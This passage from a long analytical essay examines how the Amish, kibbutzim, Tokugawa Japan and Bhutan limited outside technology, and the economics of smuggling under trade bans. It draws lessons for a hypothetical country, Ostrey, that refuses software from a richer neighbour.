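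Many members break the rule. Ems repeatedly met people who owned a mobile phone although their church forbade it, including a minister with a smartphone and a Facebook account. Ems sees this as adaptation, guided by conversation within families and churches, rather than hypocrisy. That may be generous, since the interviews were with about 30 leading members of the community. Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff (2025) report in *Amish fertility in the United States* that only 44% of Pennsylvania Dutch speakers aged 15 to 49 in American census surveys from 2000 to 2021 lived in a household without a phone. Some of these people were not Amish, and some of the phones may have been in barns, but the telephone is clearly much closer to Amish home life than it was in 1911.

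### Solar power

The Amish accepted solar panels more easily. They had rejected the electricity grid because it would tie them to the outside world and put a socket for any appliance in every room, but a panel on a shed roof needs no outside connection. Wellspring Components, an Amish company in Indiana that began as a buggy repair shop, started installing single panels about 27 years ago to run well pumps and refrigerators. Anabaptist World's *Amish embrace solar power* reports that a panel and battery that once cost more than $1,000 now cost about $150. In 2008, when fuel was expensive, dealers in Lancaster County said sales to the Amish had risen by 30 to 50% that year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Amish go solar*.

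Districts disagreed about solar power, as they had about telephones. It is common among Old Order groups in much of northern Indiana, but almost nobody uses it around Berne, in the same region. In Holmes County, Ohio, some of the first families to have solar lighting put the switch in a closet. James Mast, whose company supplies batteries for solar systems in the area, thinks the churches accepted solar power because it grew so slowly. If a modern system had arrived overnight, Mast said, "it never would have been allowed".

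The slow growth has now made appliances harder to restrict. The single rule against grid electricity used to keep out hundreds of them, and neighbours could check compliance by looking for a wire. A large solar system can run almost anything, so churches have had to make separate rules for microwaves, dishwashers and air conditioners. Kraybill, in Amish America's *Donald Kraybill on Simply Amish (Q-and-A & Giveaway)*, calls solar power hard to control and says churches generally disapprove of systems big enough to electrify a whole house.

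The limits still make a large difference. Wellspring's sales manager estimates that an Amish household in the area uses 50 kilowatt-hours a month, compared with 1,000 for other households. But a rule on appliances takes much more monitoring than a rule on wires. AI may be even harder to limit, since software takes up no space. New York Magazine's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* reports that some groups in the Ohio county with the largest Amish population have taken up ChatGPT enthusiastically.

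### Children and retention

A community that accepts few converts survives only if it raises enough children who stay. The retention rate is the share of children born into a community who stay in it as adults. Each couple has to replace two people, so if nearly all children survive to adulthood,

growth per generation = (children per woman ÷ 2) × retention rate.

The community grows if the result is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Six children and 85% retention give 3 × 0.85, or 2.55. At the same retention, 1.6 children, a typical figure for a rich country, gives 0.68. The table shows other combinations.

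| Children per woman | 60% stay | 85% stay | 97% stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 1.80 | 2.55 | 2.91 |
| 3.0 | 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.46 |
| 2.1 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| 1.6 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

The demographer Cory Anderson told Penn State that Amish women have 6.1 children on average and that about 85% of people born Amish remain. Converts add very little to the population. Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff found only 154 converts in almost a century of records, and many of them later left, according to Amish America's *Study*.

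With six children per woman, the Amish could lose almost two thirds of every generation without shrinking. Their growth therefore owes more to their birth rate than to the share of children who stay. The Young Center says the Amish population doubles about every 20 years, although at the average growth rate since 2017 doubling would take about 22 years.

These figures can make the Amish look more restrained than they are, because they count only groups that use horses and buggies. When a congregation accepts cars, as the Beachy Amish did soon after they split off in 1927, it drops out of the statistics. So the claim that the Amish have never taken up the car is partly true by definition. But so few congregations have switched, relative to the number of births, that the horse-and-buggy population has kept growing.

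### Why so few leave

Amish children have become less likely to leave as the outside world has become richer. *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish* (Greksa and Korbin, 2002) used a 1993 church directory to trace 3,768 adult children from the settlement around Geauga County, Ohio. About 31% of those born between 1928 and 1937 had left the Amish, compared with 17% of those born in the following decade and 5% of those born between 1958 and 1967. The youngest were at least 25, and most people who leave do so before that age.

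Young people in Geauga were also meeting more outsiders. Between 1973 and 1993, the share of household heads who farmed fell from 31% to 17%, and many men took factory jobs alongside non-Amish workers. In the Lancaster settlement, by contrast, more people had left as the community moved away from farming.

*The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* (Hickey, 2011) suggests that the gap between Amish life and the outside world now keeps people in, contrary to models of migration in which more people leave as the gap between two societies widens. An Amish teenager with eight years of schooling could fit into the rural America of 1930 fairly easily, but would have a much harder time in an economy that expects a college degree. Easier divorce and online pornography have also made the outside world seem more immoral to people who grew up Amish.

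The rural sociologist Joseph Donnermeyer gives much of the credit to Amish schools, which spread in the 1970s and gave children Amish teachers and classmates. He thinks fewer than 60% of young people were joining the church in the 1960s, according to Anabaptist World's *Amish population growing and moving*. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Geauga, where losses had already fallen to 17% among people who finished eighth grade by about 1961. The schools may have helped, but the improvement in Geauga began before they spread.

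Another possible reason is that people who wanted to leave did so and raised their children outside the community. In the Geauga directory, 8% of adult children had left, and they came from 22% of the families. If every child had decided independently, about a third of the families would have lost someone. Leaving therefore seems to run in families, either because parents pass on their attitudes or because having a brother outside makes leaving easier. If parents pass on their attitudes, each departure leaves the remaining community slightly more committed.

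Stricter Amish groups keep more of their young people. Hickey, citing Charles Hurst and David McConnell, reports that in Ohio in 2005 the very conservative Andy Weaver Amish retained 97%, the Old Order 86% and the more relaxed New Order 60%. Strictness may not cause all of this difference. Someone who leaves a relaxed group can join a similar church that allows cars, sometimes with the family's tacit approval, but someone who leaves a strict group has no such intermediate option.

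Whatever its cause, this difference will change the Amish over time. If an Andy Weaver group and a New Order group were the same size today and both had six children per woman, the stricter group would make up 72% of their combined population after two generations. Its share would probably be even larger, because stricter groups also tend to have bigger families.

### Baptism, schooling and mutual aid

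The Amish baptise only people old enough to choose. From about 16, young people have a period called Rumspringa, or "running around", when neither their parents nor the church supervises them closely. They then decide whether to be baptised and promise to obey the Ordnung. Someone who never joins will see less of the family and get less help from it, but someone who joins and later leaves faces excommunication and shunning. Members limit their dealings with that person, and some families break off contact.

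Shunning makes it harder to leave without anyone guarding a border, but the leaver's own relatives have to cooperate. Some groups apply it much more harshly than others, and Holmes reports that fewer people leave where it is harsher.

The Quakers, another religious minority with plain dress and strict rules, did almost the reverse. Their children were members from birth, so a teenager who misbehaved could lose membership without having chosen it. But expelled Quakers often kept close ties with the community, so little changed for them. Hickey argues that the Quakers should have been more lenient with teenagers and stricter with the people they expelled. Over the nineteenth century, Quaker communities that kept losing young people either relaxed their rules or died out.

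Amish schooling ends after eighth grade, at about 14. Wisconsin required children to attend school until 16, and fined three fathers $5 each for keeping theirs at home. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled for the fathers, finding that two more years of school would endanger their religious way of life. The state had argued that children who later left the Amish would be badly prepared, but the judges saw no evidence that those who left became a burden on anyone. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, objected that the Court had considered only the parents' wishes, when a child might want to become a pianist or an astronaut.

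Douglas had a point, because by the time Amish adults choose baptism, someone else has already decided how much schooling they got, which limits what they could earn elsewhere. Nobody knows how many more would leave with a high school education because, as Hickey points out, there is no group of Amish high school graduates to compare them with.

Language also separates the Amish from the society around them. They speak Pennsylvania Dutch, a form of German, among themselves and learn English mainly at school. But they speak English well enough to work with outsiders, so language probably does less than family to keep them in the community.

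Mutual aid gives people a more practical reason to stay. Neighbours rebuild burnt barns, look after each other's children and help pay large hospital bills. Many Amish stay out of Social Security, the public pension system, because they regard caring for the old as the church's duty. A carpenter who left at 50 could therefore lose the church's support and have little or no state pension to replace it.

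### Hospitals, customers and exemptions

The Amish do not train doctors, because nobody can become one with eight years of schooling. *Health Needs Assessment of Five Pennsylvania Plain Populations* notes that they use ordinary hospitals. They therefore benefit from medical research and equipment that a society like theirs could not have produced. This care contributes a good deal to their long lives and large surviving families. Anderson puts their life expectancy at 81.

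The Amish also need outside customers. About two thirds of Amish men now work outside farming, in construction, manufacturing and small businesses. Their customers can make limits on technology harder to keep without meaning to. Ems describes a furniture maker who did not use email and whose business was at risk because his buyers had moved all their ordering online. A service that turns emails into faxes solved the problem, but it exists only because someone thought the Amish were worth serving. During the recession that peaked in 2009, more Amish business owners began to argue that they could not compete without phones.

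The Amish have legal exemptions from the military draft, from school attendance up to 16 and from Social Security, according to EBSCO's *Amish Culture*. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that an Amish employer had to pay Social Security taxes for his Amish workers, but Congress changed the law six years later to exempt many such employers.

Governments can withdraw such exemptions. New York abolished religious exemptions from school vaccination in 2019 and later fined Amish schools that had admitted unvaccinated children. In September 2026 Amish people were asking the Supreme Court to protect their religious rights, according to WORLD's *Amish ask Supreme Court to protect religious rights* (2026).

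As pacifists, the Amish also rely on other people to defend them. American soldiers and police protect their farms, and the courts enforce their contracts. Their restraint depends on permission, because the United States government could make their way of life impossible within a few years. It has little reason to do so, since only about one American in 800 is Amish and exempting so few people costs it almost nothing. That could change if there were ten million Amish, although Holmes thinks a population of that size would also have the political influence to defend itself.

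### The kibbutz and its skilled members

The kibbutzim of Israel had a harder time than the Amish keeping their most capable people. These communities, the first founded in 1910, traditionally shared their income equally, so a manager was paid no more than a dishwasher. They welcomed new technology and educated their children well. A talented member could therefore earn much more by moving to a city, without having to learn another language.

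The economist Ran Abramitzky found in *Testing Self-Selection in Migration* that kibbutz members who left had more education than those who stayed, and that newcomers had earned less than comparable Israelis who did not join. The data cover only 1983 to 1995, and *Review of The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, which discusses his later book, warns against generalising to longer periods.

Shared property worked against this pull. Members owned no house or savings they could take with them, so leaving meant giving up their share of what the kibbutz had built up. As Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine, "you can take your brain with you", but not a share of the swimming pool. A financial crisis in the late 1980s made it possible to test this, because it hit some kibbutzim much harder than others. *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2008) found that wealthier kibbutzim lost fewer members and could afford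 to share more equally. Kibbutzim still exist, but since the late 1990s most have replaced the equal pay that made them unusual with different pay for different jobs.

Belief also mattered in the kibbutzim, though less with time. The founders had chosen equality, but their grandchildren were born into it and were less zealous. The Amish ask each generation to make its own choice, which may be one reason their commitment has not faded in the same way. They also let people keep what they earn, so a successful Amish furniture maker has less reason to leave than a successful kibbutz manager did.

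The kibbutz example suggests that Ostrey could use a public investment fund like Norway's to discourage emigration. If the fund paid dividends only to residents, an engineer who moved to Calder would give up a share of the country's wealth as well as a home. The fund would have to be large to compete with a salary four times as high.

### Why a country cannot simply copy them

The Amish show that a small community can live beside a much richer society for more than a century, trade with it every day, and grow. But they are the survivors among many similar groups, and other Amish branches were absorbed. In Europe, where the Amish began, the last congregation merged with the Mennonites in 1937. In the United States, most Amish people took the more liberal side in the divisions of the 1860s and 1870s, and their churches later became Mennonite too.

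Small districts also help. The average district has fewer than 130 people, counting children, so everyone notices a new wire or an absence from church on Sunday. Pollock, in *Kibbutz Research*, quotes Abramitzky's similar explanation of why kibbutzim stay small, which is that social ties help to stop members from living off each other's work. Ostrey has three million people, so a surgeon who emigrates will mostly be leaving strangers.

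Amish districts vary in strictness, so a family that finds its own too strict or too lax can move to another. In the Geauga study, between 14 and 20% of the older adult children had moved to another settlement, so some people who might otherwise have left the Amish had somewhere else to go. A single national rule would not give people this choice, but Ostrey could offer it by letting each province decide how much software to allow.

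Ostrey would still need more children. With 1.6 children per woman and Amish retention, its population would shrink from three million to fewer than one million after three generations. At 85% retention, it would need about 2.35 children per woman to stay the same size, and almost no rich country has that many.

Ostrey's biggest difficulty is education. An Amish community can end school at 14 because other Americans become its doctors and engineers. Ostrey refuses the software that would do this work, so it has to train thousands of its own people in the skills that Calder pays most for. Ostrey also has no vote in Calder. When Wisconsin fined three Amish fathers, they could appeal to a court they shared with the state. If Calder stopped selling medicines to Ostrey, patients there would have no such court.

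## How did Tokugawa Japan and Bhutan hold foreign technology out?

Tokugawa Japan and Bhutan had their own borders and governments, unlike the Amish, who keep their limits inside a country that supplies them with hospitals, courts and soldiers. From the 1630s to the 1850s the Tokugawa shoguns, a line of military rulers, admitted very few Europeans to Japan and forbade most Japanese to leave. Bhutan, a Buddhist kingdom in the Himalayas, had no motor road until the early 1960s and no television service until 1999.

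The shoguns worried more about Christianity and rival lords than about technology, and Bhutan's kings worried more about their country's independence and culture. Even so, both countries went without machines that richer societies had.

### The edicts of the 1630s

Between 1633 and 1639 the shogun's government sent five sets of orders to its magistrates in the south-western port of Nagasaki. Vaporis (2012), in *Regulating Foreign Relations*, translates two of them. The orders of 1635 forbade Japanese ships to sail abroad and set the death penalty for anyone who left in secret or came home after living abroad. Informers could earn silver by reporting Christian priests. Other clauses dealt with ordinary business, such as pricing imported raw silk. In 1639 the government banned Portuguese ships, which had been smuggling in missionaries, and threatened to behead everyone aboard any that came.

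An older rule, which Vaporis dates to 1605, restricted a technology directly by banning the construction of ships that could carry more than 500 koku of rice, or about 75 tonnes. This ruled out oceangoing vessels. Japan had shipwrights who could build them, so the rule was restraint in the strict sense. Together with the travel ban, it ended a licensed trade with South-East Asia that had prospered for decades.

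The Tokugawa government wanted to control trade rather than stop it, because lords who dealt directly with Europeans could buy guns and find allies. It expelled the Portuguese only after the Dutch, who had no interest in converting anyone, had promised to make up the lost trade. Arano, in *Foreign Relations in Early Modern Japan*, describes four "portals" that stayed open.

| Portal | Who ran it | Partner | Typical imports |
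|---|---|---|---|
| Nagasaki | The shogun's magistrates and the city's merchants | Chinese and Dutch traders | Silk, later sugar and medicines |
| Tsushima | The Sō family | Korea | Ginseng, Chinese silk |
| Satsuma | The Shimazu family | The Ryukyu kingdom, now Okinawa | Black sugar, Chinese goods |
| Matsumae | The Matsumae family | The Ainu of Hokkaido | Herring for fertiliser |

The historian Ronald Toby did much to overturn the older picture of a sealed Japan. Wigen (2000), in *Japanese Perspectives on the Time/Space of 'Early Modernity'*, quotes his 1984 book on Tokugawa diplomacy, where he argues that Japan "remained integrated into the East Asian region" in trade, scholarship and defence. Korea sent twelve embassies to the shoguns, and the Ryukyu kingdom sent eighteen. More than 500 Japanese lived in a compound at the Korean port of Busan at any given time. Arano infers from this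 that the travel ban covered only the seas under the Nagasaki magistrates. The Japanese word for "closed country" dates only from 1801, when a scholar coined it to translate a Dutch term.

Toby's correction matters less for Western machines, because Japan had so little contact with Europe. After 1700 only about twenty people lived at the Dutch post on Dejima, an artificial island in Nagasaki harbour, and the Dutch could send one ship a year. Books got through more easily than goods. The government had banned Chinese books that touched on Christianity, but it relaxed the ban in 1720. In 1774 a group of physicians published a translation of a Dutch anatomy text. *Japan and the World, 1450–1770* describes scholars who took up European map-making, perspective drawing and telescopes, with official encouragement. Yet very little Western technology reached Japanese workshops, according to Bernhofen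 and Brown's *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade* (2005).

### Learning to make the imports

In the seventeenth century Japan paid for Chinese silk with silver, and its trade with China and Korea grew after the Portuguese left. Then the mines began to run out. In 1715 the government limited imports to what the country could pay for and encouraged people to produce silk and ginseng at home. Farmers also took up cotton and sugar cane, and Japan eventually grew so much sugar that the price of imported sugar collapsed. Philipp von Siebold, a German physician who lived in Japan in the 1820s, called Japan a world of its own that could prosper without European trade.

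By the 1820s no foreign supplier had much leverage over Japan. Japan could replace most of what it had once imported because it had about 30 million people and farmland that ran from the subtropical south to the snowy north. The Choctaw, by contrast, borrowed to go on buying foreign goods when their deerskins ran out.

Tokugawa Japan was also the stronger side in much of its remaining trade. Arano concludes that its self-sufficiency owed much to its exploitation of the Ainu, the Ryukyu people and especially the Amami Islanders, who grew sugar for the Satsuma lords.

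### Did Japan give up the gun?

In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, who taught English at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese, who had fought their sixteenth-century civil wars with muskets, stopped using them after 1637 and lived almost without guns for more than 200 years. The book made Japan a famous example among people who hope to abandon dangerous technology, and its story appealed to readers who dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons.

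Japanese historians reject the claim that Tokugawa Japan gave up guns. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) collects their evidence, much of it from registers that local lords kept. Villagers in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns and the warriors only 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and by 1836 the number of guns had risen to 586. Villagers needed guns to hunt and to keep boar and deer off their crops. One lord confiscated 324 guns after the great rebellion of 1637–38, and his successor gave them back the following year.

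Shooting at people largely disappeared. Enomoto describes an informal understanding in which lords did not fire on protesting villagers, and villagers used their guns only to signal to each other. Villages also decided who could keep a gun, and one took a gun away from a man it considered selfish. This restraint in using guns lasted for generations. It worked through neighbours who knew each other, much as an Amish district's rules do.

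Perrin's account is partly right, because Japan did stop improving its guns. Its weapons technology stagnated for two centuries, and buyers prized Western muskets when they could get them. But a country at peace, with no enemy offshore, has little reason to pay for better guns, so peace could explain the stagnation without anyone having renounced guns. Perrin also thought the episode proved that an economy without growth could support a prosperous and civilised life. Watt (1979), reviewing the book in *A Giant Step Back*, could not see how the episode proved this. Japan's economy was in any case growing, at somewhere between 0.15% and 0.4% per person a year.

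### The price of isolation

Japan went from almost no trade to almost free trade within seven years of 1859, which let Bernhofen and Brown estimate what isolation had cost. They asked how much more income Japan would have needed in 1851–53 to afford, at its own prices, the goods it could have consumed if it had been trading. Nobody recorded consumption at the time, so they used trade figures to find the most the gain could have been:

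largest possible gain = (imports − exports, both valued at Japan's old prices) ÷ national income.

If Japan exports silk that was worth 100 at home before trade began and gets cloth that would have cost 130 there, it gains at most 30. The true gain is smaller if farmers can produce the extra silk only by giving up more and more of other crops. Bernhofen and Brown think Japan's true gain was probably close to the maximum, because silk and tea output grew quickly without steep increases in price.

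They used trade records from 1868 to 1875, before Western machinery arrived in quantity, and scaled them down to allow for growth since the early 1850s. The gain from trade came to about 0.22 gold ryō per person. Income per person was harder to establish, so they worked forwards from an 1840 estimate for one region and backwards from national figures for around 1880. This gave an income of 2.4 to 4.1 ryō, which put the gain at 5.4 to 9.1% of income. They settled on 8 to 9% as the upper bound.

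Nearly two thirds of the gain came from woollen cloth and muskets. Bernhofen and Brown priced the woollens from the few pieces that traders sold before the opening, at two and a half to almost five times the Canton price, so this part of the estimate is less secure. Their estimate is still far more careful than an older one of up to 65%, which included years when foreign technology was already arriving.

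A loss of 8 or 9% is surprisingly small for two centuries of isolation, but it includes only what Japan could have gained by making more silk and less cloth with its existing methods, and leaves out what it could have gained by learning new ones. Between the 1780s and 1840, new machinery cut the real price of cotton cloth abroad by three quarters, while the Japanese still spun by hand and made iron in small batches, much as Europeans had in the fifteenth century.

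The economic historian Angus Maddison roughly estimated that by 1850 income per head in Britain was more than three times Japan's. Isolation did not cause the whole gap, since India traded with Britain and was also poor. The gap was nearly as wide as the one between Calder and Ostrey, but hardly anyone in Japan had seen how the British lived.

### American warships and the opening of Japan

Japan's foreign trade was shrinking before anyone threatened the country. Its exports through the Dutch and Chinese fell from about 1.4 cents per person in 1825 to 1.2 cents in the mid-1840s. If trade or foreign culture had been wearing the policy down, the policy should have loosened during that time. Smugglers were active at times, but the merchants and lords who lived by legal foreign trade held monopolies that a wider opening would have destroyed.

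Threats had much more effect. In 1825 the government told coastal officials to fire on any Western ship, and not to worry if they hit a Dutch one by mistake, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Foreign Crisis and the Meiji Restoration*. In July 1842 the head of the Dutch post reported that Britain planned to force Japan's ports open after the Opium War with China. About five weeks later the government withdrew the order to fire and told officials to give passing ships firewood and water.

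It still offered them no trade, however. *King Willem II's 1844 Letter to the Shogun* (Matsukata, 2011) recounts how the Dutch king warned that Japan might face war unless it softened its laws against foreigners. The shogun's councillors replied in 1845 that ancestral law limited Japan to its four existing partners, and that they would return any further letters unopened. Officials debated whether to be stricter or slightly more conciliatory, but largely ignored the option of opening the country. The policy had developed piecemeal, but it had become a sacred tradition by the time it was growing dangerous to keep.

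The Dutch did not want Japan's seclusion to end. Matsukata finds that the king's letter was mainly an attempt to learn whether Japan was about to admit other Western traders, which would have ended the Dutch monopoly. In 1851 the Dutch colonial government even left American plans out of its yearly news report to the shogun.

Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four American warships in July 1853 and threatened to use them. Japan signed a first treaty in 1854 and a commercial one in 1858, and its ports opened in July 1859. The Western powers kept Japan's tariffs at 5% or less, and in 1864 their ships shelled the port of Shimonoseki to end resistance. Bernhofen and Brown also call the opening forced in a later summary of their research. Economic and cultural pull had barely weakened the policy by 1853. Interest in Western learning was growing, but much of the new interest was in weapons that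 might keep Westerners out.

Once the ports were open, trade changed Japan quickly. Imports per person grew a hundredfold by the early 1870s, and up to a fifth of the workforce moved out of cotton textiles. Demand for foreign goods may have existed long before people had a chance to see or buy them. Many of the men who overthrew the shogun in 1868 had wanted to expel the foreigners, but in office they imported Western industry and built a modern army, as Dafoe's theory of military competition would predict.

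### Bhutan lets the world in slowly

Bhutan has fewer than 800,000 people and lies between India and Tibet. In 1910 Britain promised not to interfere in its internal affairs in return for guiding its foreign relations, and independent India took over that role in 1949. Bhutan traded mainly with Tibet until China crushed the Tibetan uprising of 1959. Bhutan then closed its northern border and accepted Indian aid. In 1962 the first motor road cut the journey up from the Indian plains from about six days on foot or by mule to several hours. As in Japan, the change began more from fear of a powerful country than from a wish for foreign goods.

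But Bhutan could choose how fast to open up. It admitted its first paying tourists in 1974, at a fixed daily rate. In 1989 the government ordered people to take down their satellite dishes. By 1998 many households rented videos, and people in the capital watched that year's football World Cup on a big screen. In 1999, to mark the 25th anniversary of his coronation, King Jigme Singye Wangchuck allowed television and the internet. He warned that both could do harm as well as good, and asked people to use their judgement.

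Within a few years, cable companies were offering dozens of mostly foreign channels. Newspapers blamed television for crime and for children copying American wrestlers, and the authorities removed some channels. Television's role is hard to judge because towns and youth unemployment were growing at the same time.

The same king had said in the 1970s that Gross National Happiness was more important than Gross National Product, and the constitution of 2008 requires the state to promote the conditions for it. The government measures it with a survey of nine areas of life, including health, education, use of time and culture. People count as happy if they have enough of what they need in roughly two thirds of the index, weighted by importance. The overall score is

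share who are happy + (share who are not × the average share of conditions they do meet).

In 2022 about 48% of people counted as happy, and the others met about 58% of the conditions on average. That gave a score of 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.58, or 0.78, up from 0.76 in 2015. By the government's measure, life was improving just before young people began to leave in record numbers.

Bhutan's protection of its culture also had victims. In the late 1980s the government made people wear national dress in public and stopped schools from teaching Nepali. By the early 1990s about 100,000 Nepali speakers from the south, perhaps a sixth of the population, had fled or been expelled. Most of them eventually settled in the United States.

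Bhutan's tourist fee shows how economic pressure can loosen a restriction without ending it. After the pandemic, Bhutan raised the fee to $200 a night, on top of hotels and food. Too few people came, so in September 2023 the government halved it to $100 for four years. Indians pay 1,200 rupees, or about $14. About 145,000 visitors came in 2024, less than half as many as in 2019.

### What India could withhold

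India accounts for roughly four fifths of Bhutan's trade. Bhutan's main export is hydroelectricity, which it sells to India from dams that India largely financed. In winter, when the rivers run low, Bhutan buys power back. Its currency is pegged one-to-one to the Indian rupee. India has also pledged 100 billion rupees, or about $1.2 billion, toward Bhutan's development plan for 2024 to 2029.

In July 2013, shortly before a Bhutanese election, India stopped subsidising the cooking gas and kerosene it sold to Bhutan, and the price of cooking gas more than doubled. Indian officials said an agreement had expired. Many people in Bhutan thought India was punishing their prime minister for meeting the Chinese premier the year before. His party lost the election, and India soon restored the subsidies.

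If India intended a threat, it concerned China. India has shown no interest in how many television channels Bhutan allows or what it charges tourists. Bhutan's government has been free to decide such matters partly because it has stayed close to India on security, and it still has no diplomatic relations with China. The neighbouring kingdom of Sikkim, also under India's protection, became an Indian state in 1975.

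### Leaving for Australia

Bhutan's more urgent problem is emigration. Around 1.5% of the population moved to Australia in the year to July 2023, mostly as students and their families, and many settled in Perth. At that rate, if births matched deaths, the population would halve in about 46 years. East Germany lost about 1.2% of its people in 1960, the year before it built the Wall. The Australian figure overstates Bhutan's loss because some students will come home, but it also leaves out people who went to other countries. In late 2024 the American television programme *60 Minutes* reported that 9% of the population had left, most of them young.

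Bhutanese have clear reasons to move to Australia. Income per head there is about sixteen times Bhutan's at market exchange rates, and youth unemployment in Bhutan reached nearly 29% in 2022. Bhutanese schools have taught mainly in English since the 1960s, so a graduate can study or work in Perth without learning a new language. Teaching in English may have increased emigration more than television did.

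The losses are heavy in Bhutan's civil service, where nearly 5,000 of roughly 30,000 employees left their jobs in 2023, including many teachers and nurses. Bhutanese women have fewer than two children on average, so births will not make up for these losses for long.

Bhutan's government has tried to make staying more attractive. In 2023 it gave civil servants a large pay rise, funded partly by about $100 million from selling bitcoin, which a state company mines with hydropower. In October 2024 King Jigme Khesar Namgyel Wangchuck visited Perth, Sydney and Canberra, where he told thousands of emigrants about Gelephu Mindfulness City, a project he had announced in December 2023.

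The city is to cover more than 1,000 square kilometres near the Indian border, with an international airport and its own laws, some borrowed from Singapore and Abu Dhabi. The planners hope to attract finance, technology and health companies that would pay well enough to bring emigrants home. They expect about 150,000 residents within a decade and perhaps a million eventually. That would be more people than all of Bhutan has today, and most of them would have to be foreigners. The project could save Bhutan's economy but make Bhutanese a minority in the country's largest city.

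Australia may do more than Gelephu to slow emigration from Bhutan in the next few years. It has raised the savings and English scores it requires of foreign students, and in July 2024 it more than doubled their visa fee to A$1,600.

### Distance, size, neighbours and exits

Distance protected both countries until transport and communications improved. Steamships brought Japan within easy reach of Western navies, while roads, aircraft and the internet connected Bhutan to the outside world peacefully. A student in Bhutan can see what a cousin earns in Perth, but a Japanese farmer in 1840 had no way to compare his life with a British worker's.

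Size mattered more for goods than for ideas. Japan could replace imported silk, cotton and sugar with its own, but a country of Bhutan's size could not make its own trucks and medicines under any policy. Bhutan therefore had to depend on another country, and it chose India. Japan had no protector in 1853. The Dutch wanted its restrictions to last but were too weak to defend them, and China had just lost a war to Britain. India does protect Bhutan, which has kept its independence but given India great leverage over it.

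The two governments also had opposite policies on emigration. Japan threatened emigrants with death, and the threat seems to have caused it few problems, because life at home was improving and few people knew of anywhere better. Bhutan lets its people leave, and it would struggle to stop them because they can enter India without a visa and fly on from Delhi. An exit ban would need India's help, as East Germany's had needed Hungary's.

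## Do bans on foreign goods leak?

Bhutan's order to take down satellite dishes and Japan's edicts of the 1630s both depended on officials noticing what came into the country. If Ostrey forbids Calder's software tutors, someone will try to sell them there, and officials will not catch every seller. But smuggled goods usually cost more than legal ones, so a leaky ban can still keep most people from buying.

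### What a smuggler has to charge

Suppose a smuggler buys devices in Calder for $100 each, and Ostrey's customs officers seize half of them. Each device she sells has to pay for two, so she breaks even at $200. In general, if officers seize a share q of the shipments,

price inside = cost outside ÷ (1 − q).

Catching 50% of shipments therefore only doubles the price, and catching 80% multiplies it by five. The price rises slowly at first and then steeply, as it does when a dominant supplier withholds a good that is hard to replace. For a device that would cost $100 without seizures, going from no seizures to 50% adds $100 to the price, while going from 90% to 95% adds $1,000.

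*The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006), which takes drugs as its main example, adds the cost of penalties and of avoiding capture. If the smuggler also spends $20 a device on bribes and false papers, and pays a $60 fine for each one that officers seize, she needs a price of $300 instead of $200. A higher fine raises the price further, so smugglers who escape earn more. Bribes can also lower the price, because an officer who takes money seizes less.

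When the price of a good rises, how much people keep buying depends on how badly they want it. In the table, a 1% rise in price cuts purchases by about 0.5% when people are reluctant to give up the good, and by about 1.5% when they can easily find a substitute. The first figure is roughly what Becker and colleagues report for illegal drugs.

| Share seized | Price, compared with outside | Purchases left, stubborn demand | Purchases left, flexible demand |
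|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 71% | 35% |
| 80% | 5 times | 45% | 9% |
| 95% | 20 times | 22% | 1% |

With stubborn demand, stricter enforcement also makes smuggling a bigger business. When the price doubles, buyers spend 41% more, and that money pays for more boats, bribes and people. With flexible demand, they spend 29% less after the same price increase. Ostrey should therefore find it much easier to keep out software tutors, since it has human ones, than a cancer drug that nobody there can make.

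The formula gives the highest price a good is likely to reach if smugglers compete. If people can make something similar at home for less, or decide they can do without it, the price stays lower and smuggling does not pay.

### Silk and pirates on the Ming coast

China's Ming dynasty banned private sea trade in the fourteenth century but long enforced the ban loosely. According to the Independent Institute's *Do You Want Pirates?*, an opinion piece from an American free-market think tank, a crackdown in 1550 destroyed about 1,200 boats. Officials also put households into groups of ten and threatened to execute the whole group if one member traded illegally. Foreigners still wanted Chinese silk, and merchants who could no longer buy it began raiding coastal towns for it. Pirate attacks rose from about one a year to about thirty.

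*Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China* (Kung and Ma, 2014) compares coastal prefectures between 1550 and 1567 and finds that the rise in attacks was 1.3 times greater in those better suited to making silk, where people had the most trade to lose. This makes it hard to blame the piracy on general disorder alone. The coast also had a trade in human beings, which Zurndorfer's *Human Trafficking and Piracy in Early Modern East Asia* links to the Ming court's economic policies.

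In 1567 the Ming government legalised private trade through a port in Fujian province, but still banned trade with Japan. Many pirates became merchants again. Ming armies had already beaten some of the largest pirate bands, so legal trade wasn't the only reason for the calm that followed.

This is the only one of the four historical cases in which illegal trade did much to end a ban, and it did so through violence. Officials could have tolerated some smuggled silk, but the ban had also taken away the living of armed seafarers who sold Chinese goods abroad. Ostrey's rule leaves its timber exporters free to sell, so it gives nobody a comparable reason to fight.

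### The fat captains of Nagasaki

Much of the smuggling at Nagasaki came from traders who had more to sell than the Tokugawa government's limits allowed. The government capped the value of Chinese trade in 1685, but nearly 200 Chinese ships arrived in 1688. The government turned many away with unsold cargo, which some of them sold to Japanese boats offshore. It then cut the number of ships to 70 a year and confined Chinese merchants to a walled quarter, partly to stop smuggling. In 1715 it cut the number to 30, and ships without a licence began waiting off northern Kyushu for customers.

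The Dutch smuggled too. Carl Peter Thunberg, a Swedish naturalist who came to Nagasaki in 1775 as the Dutch post's physician, wrote that officials had long searched everyone except the ship's captain and the head of the post. Captains therefore wore an enormous padded coat and went ashore in it three times a day, sometimes carrying so much that two sailors had to hold them up. The government ended the exemption that year, and Thunberg wrote that many Japanese, who had thought all Dutch captains were fat, were astonished to see the captain looking so much smaller.

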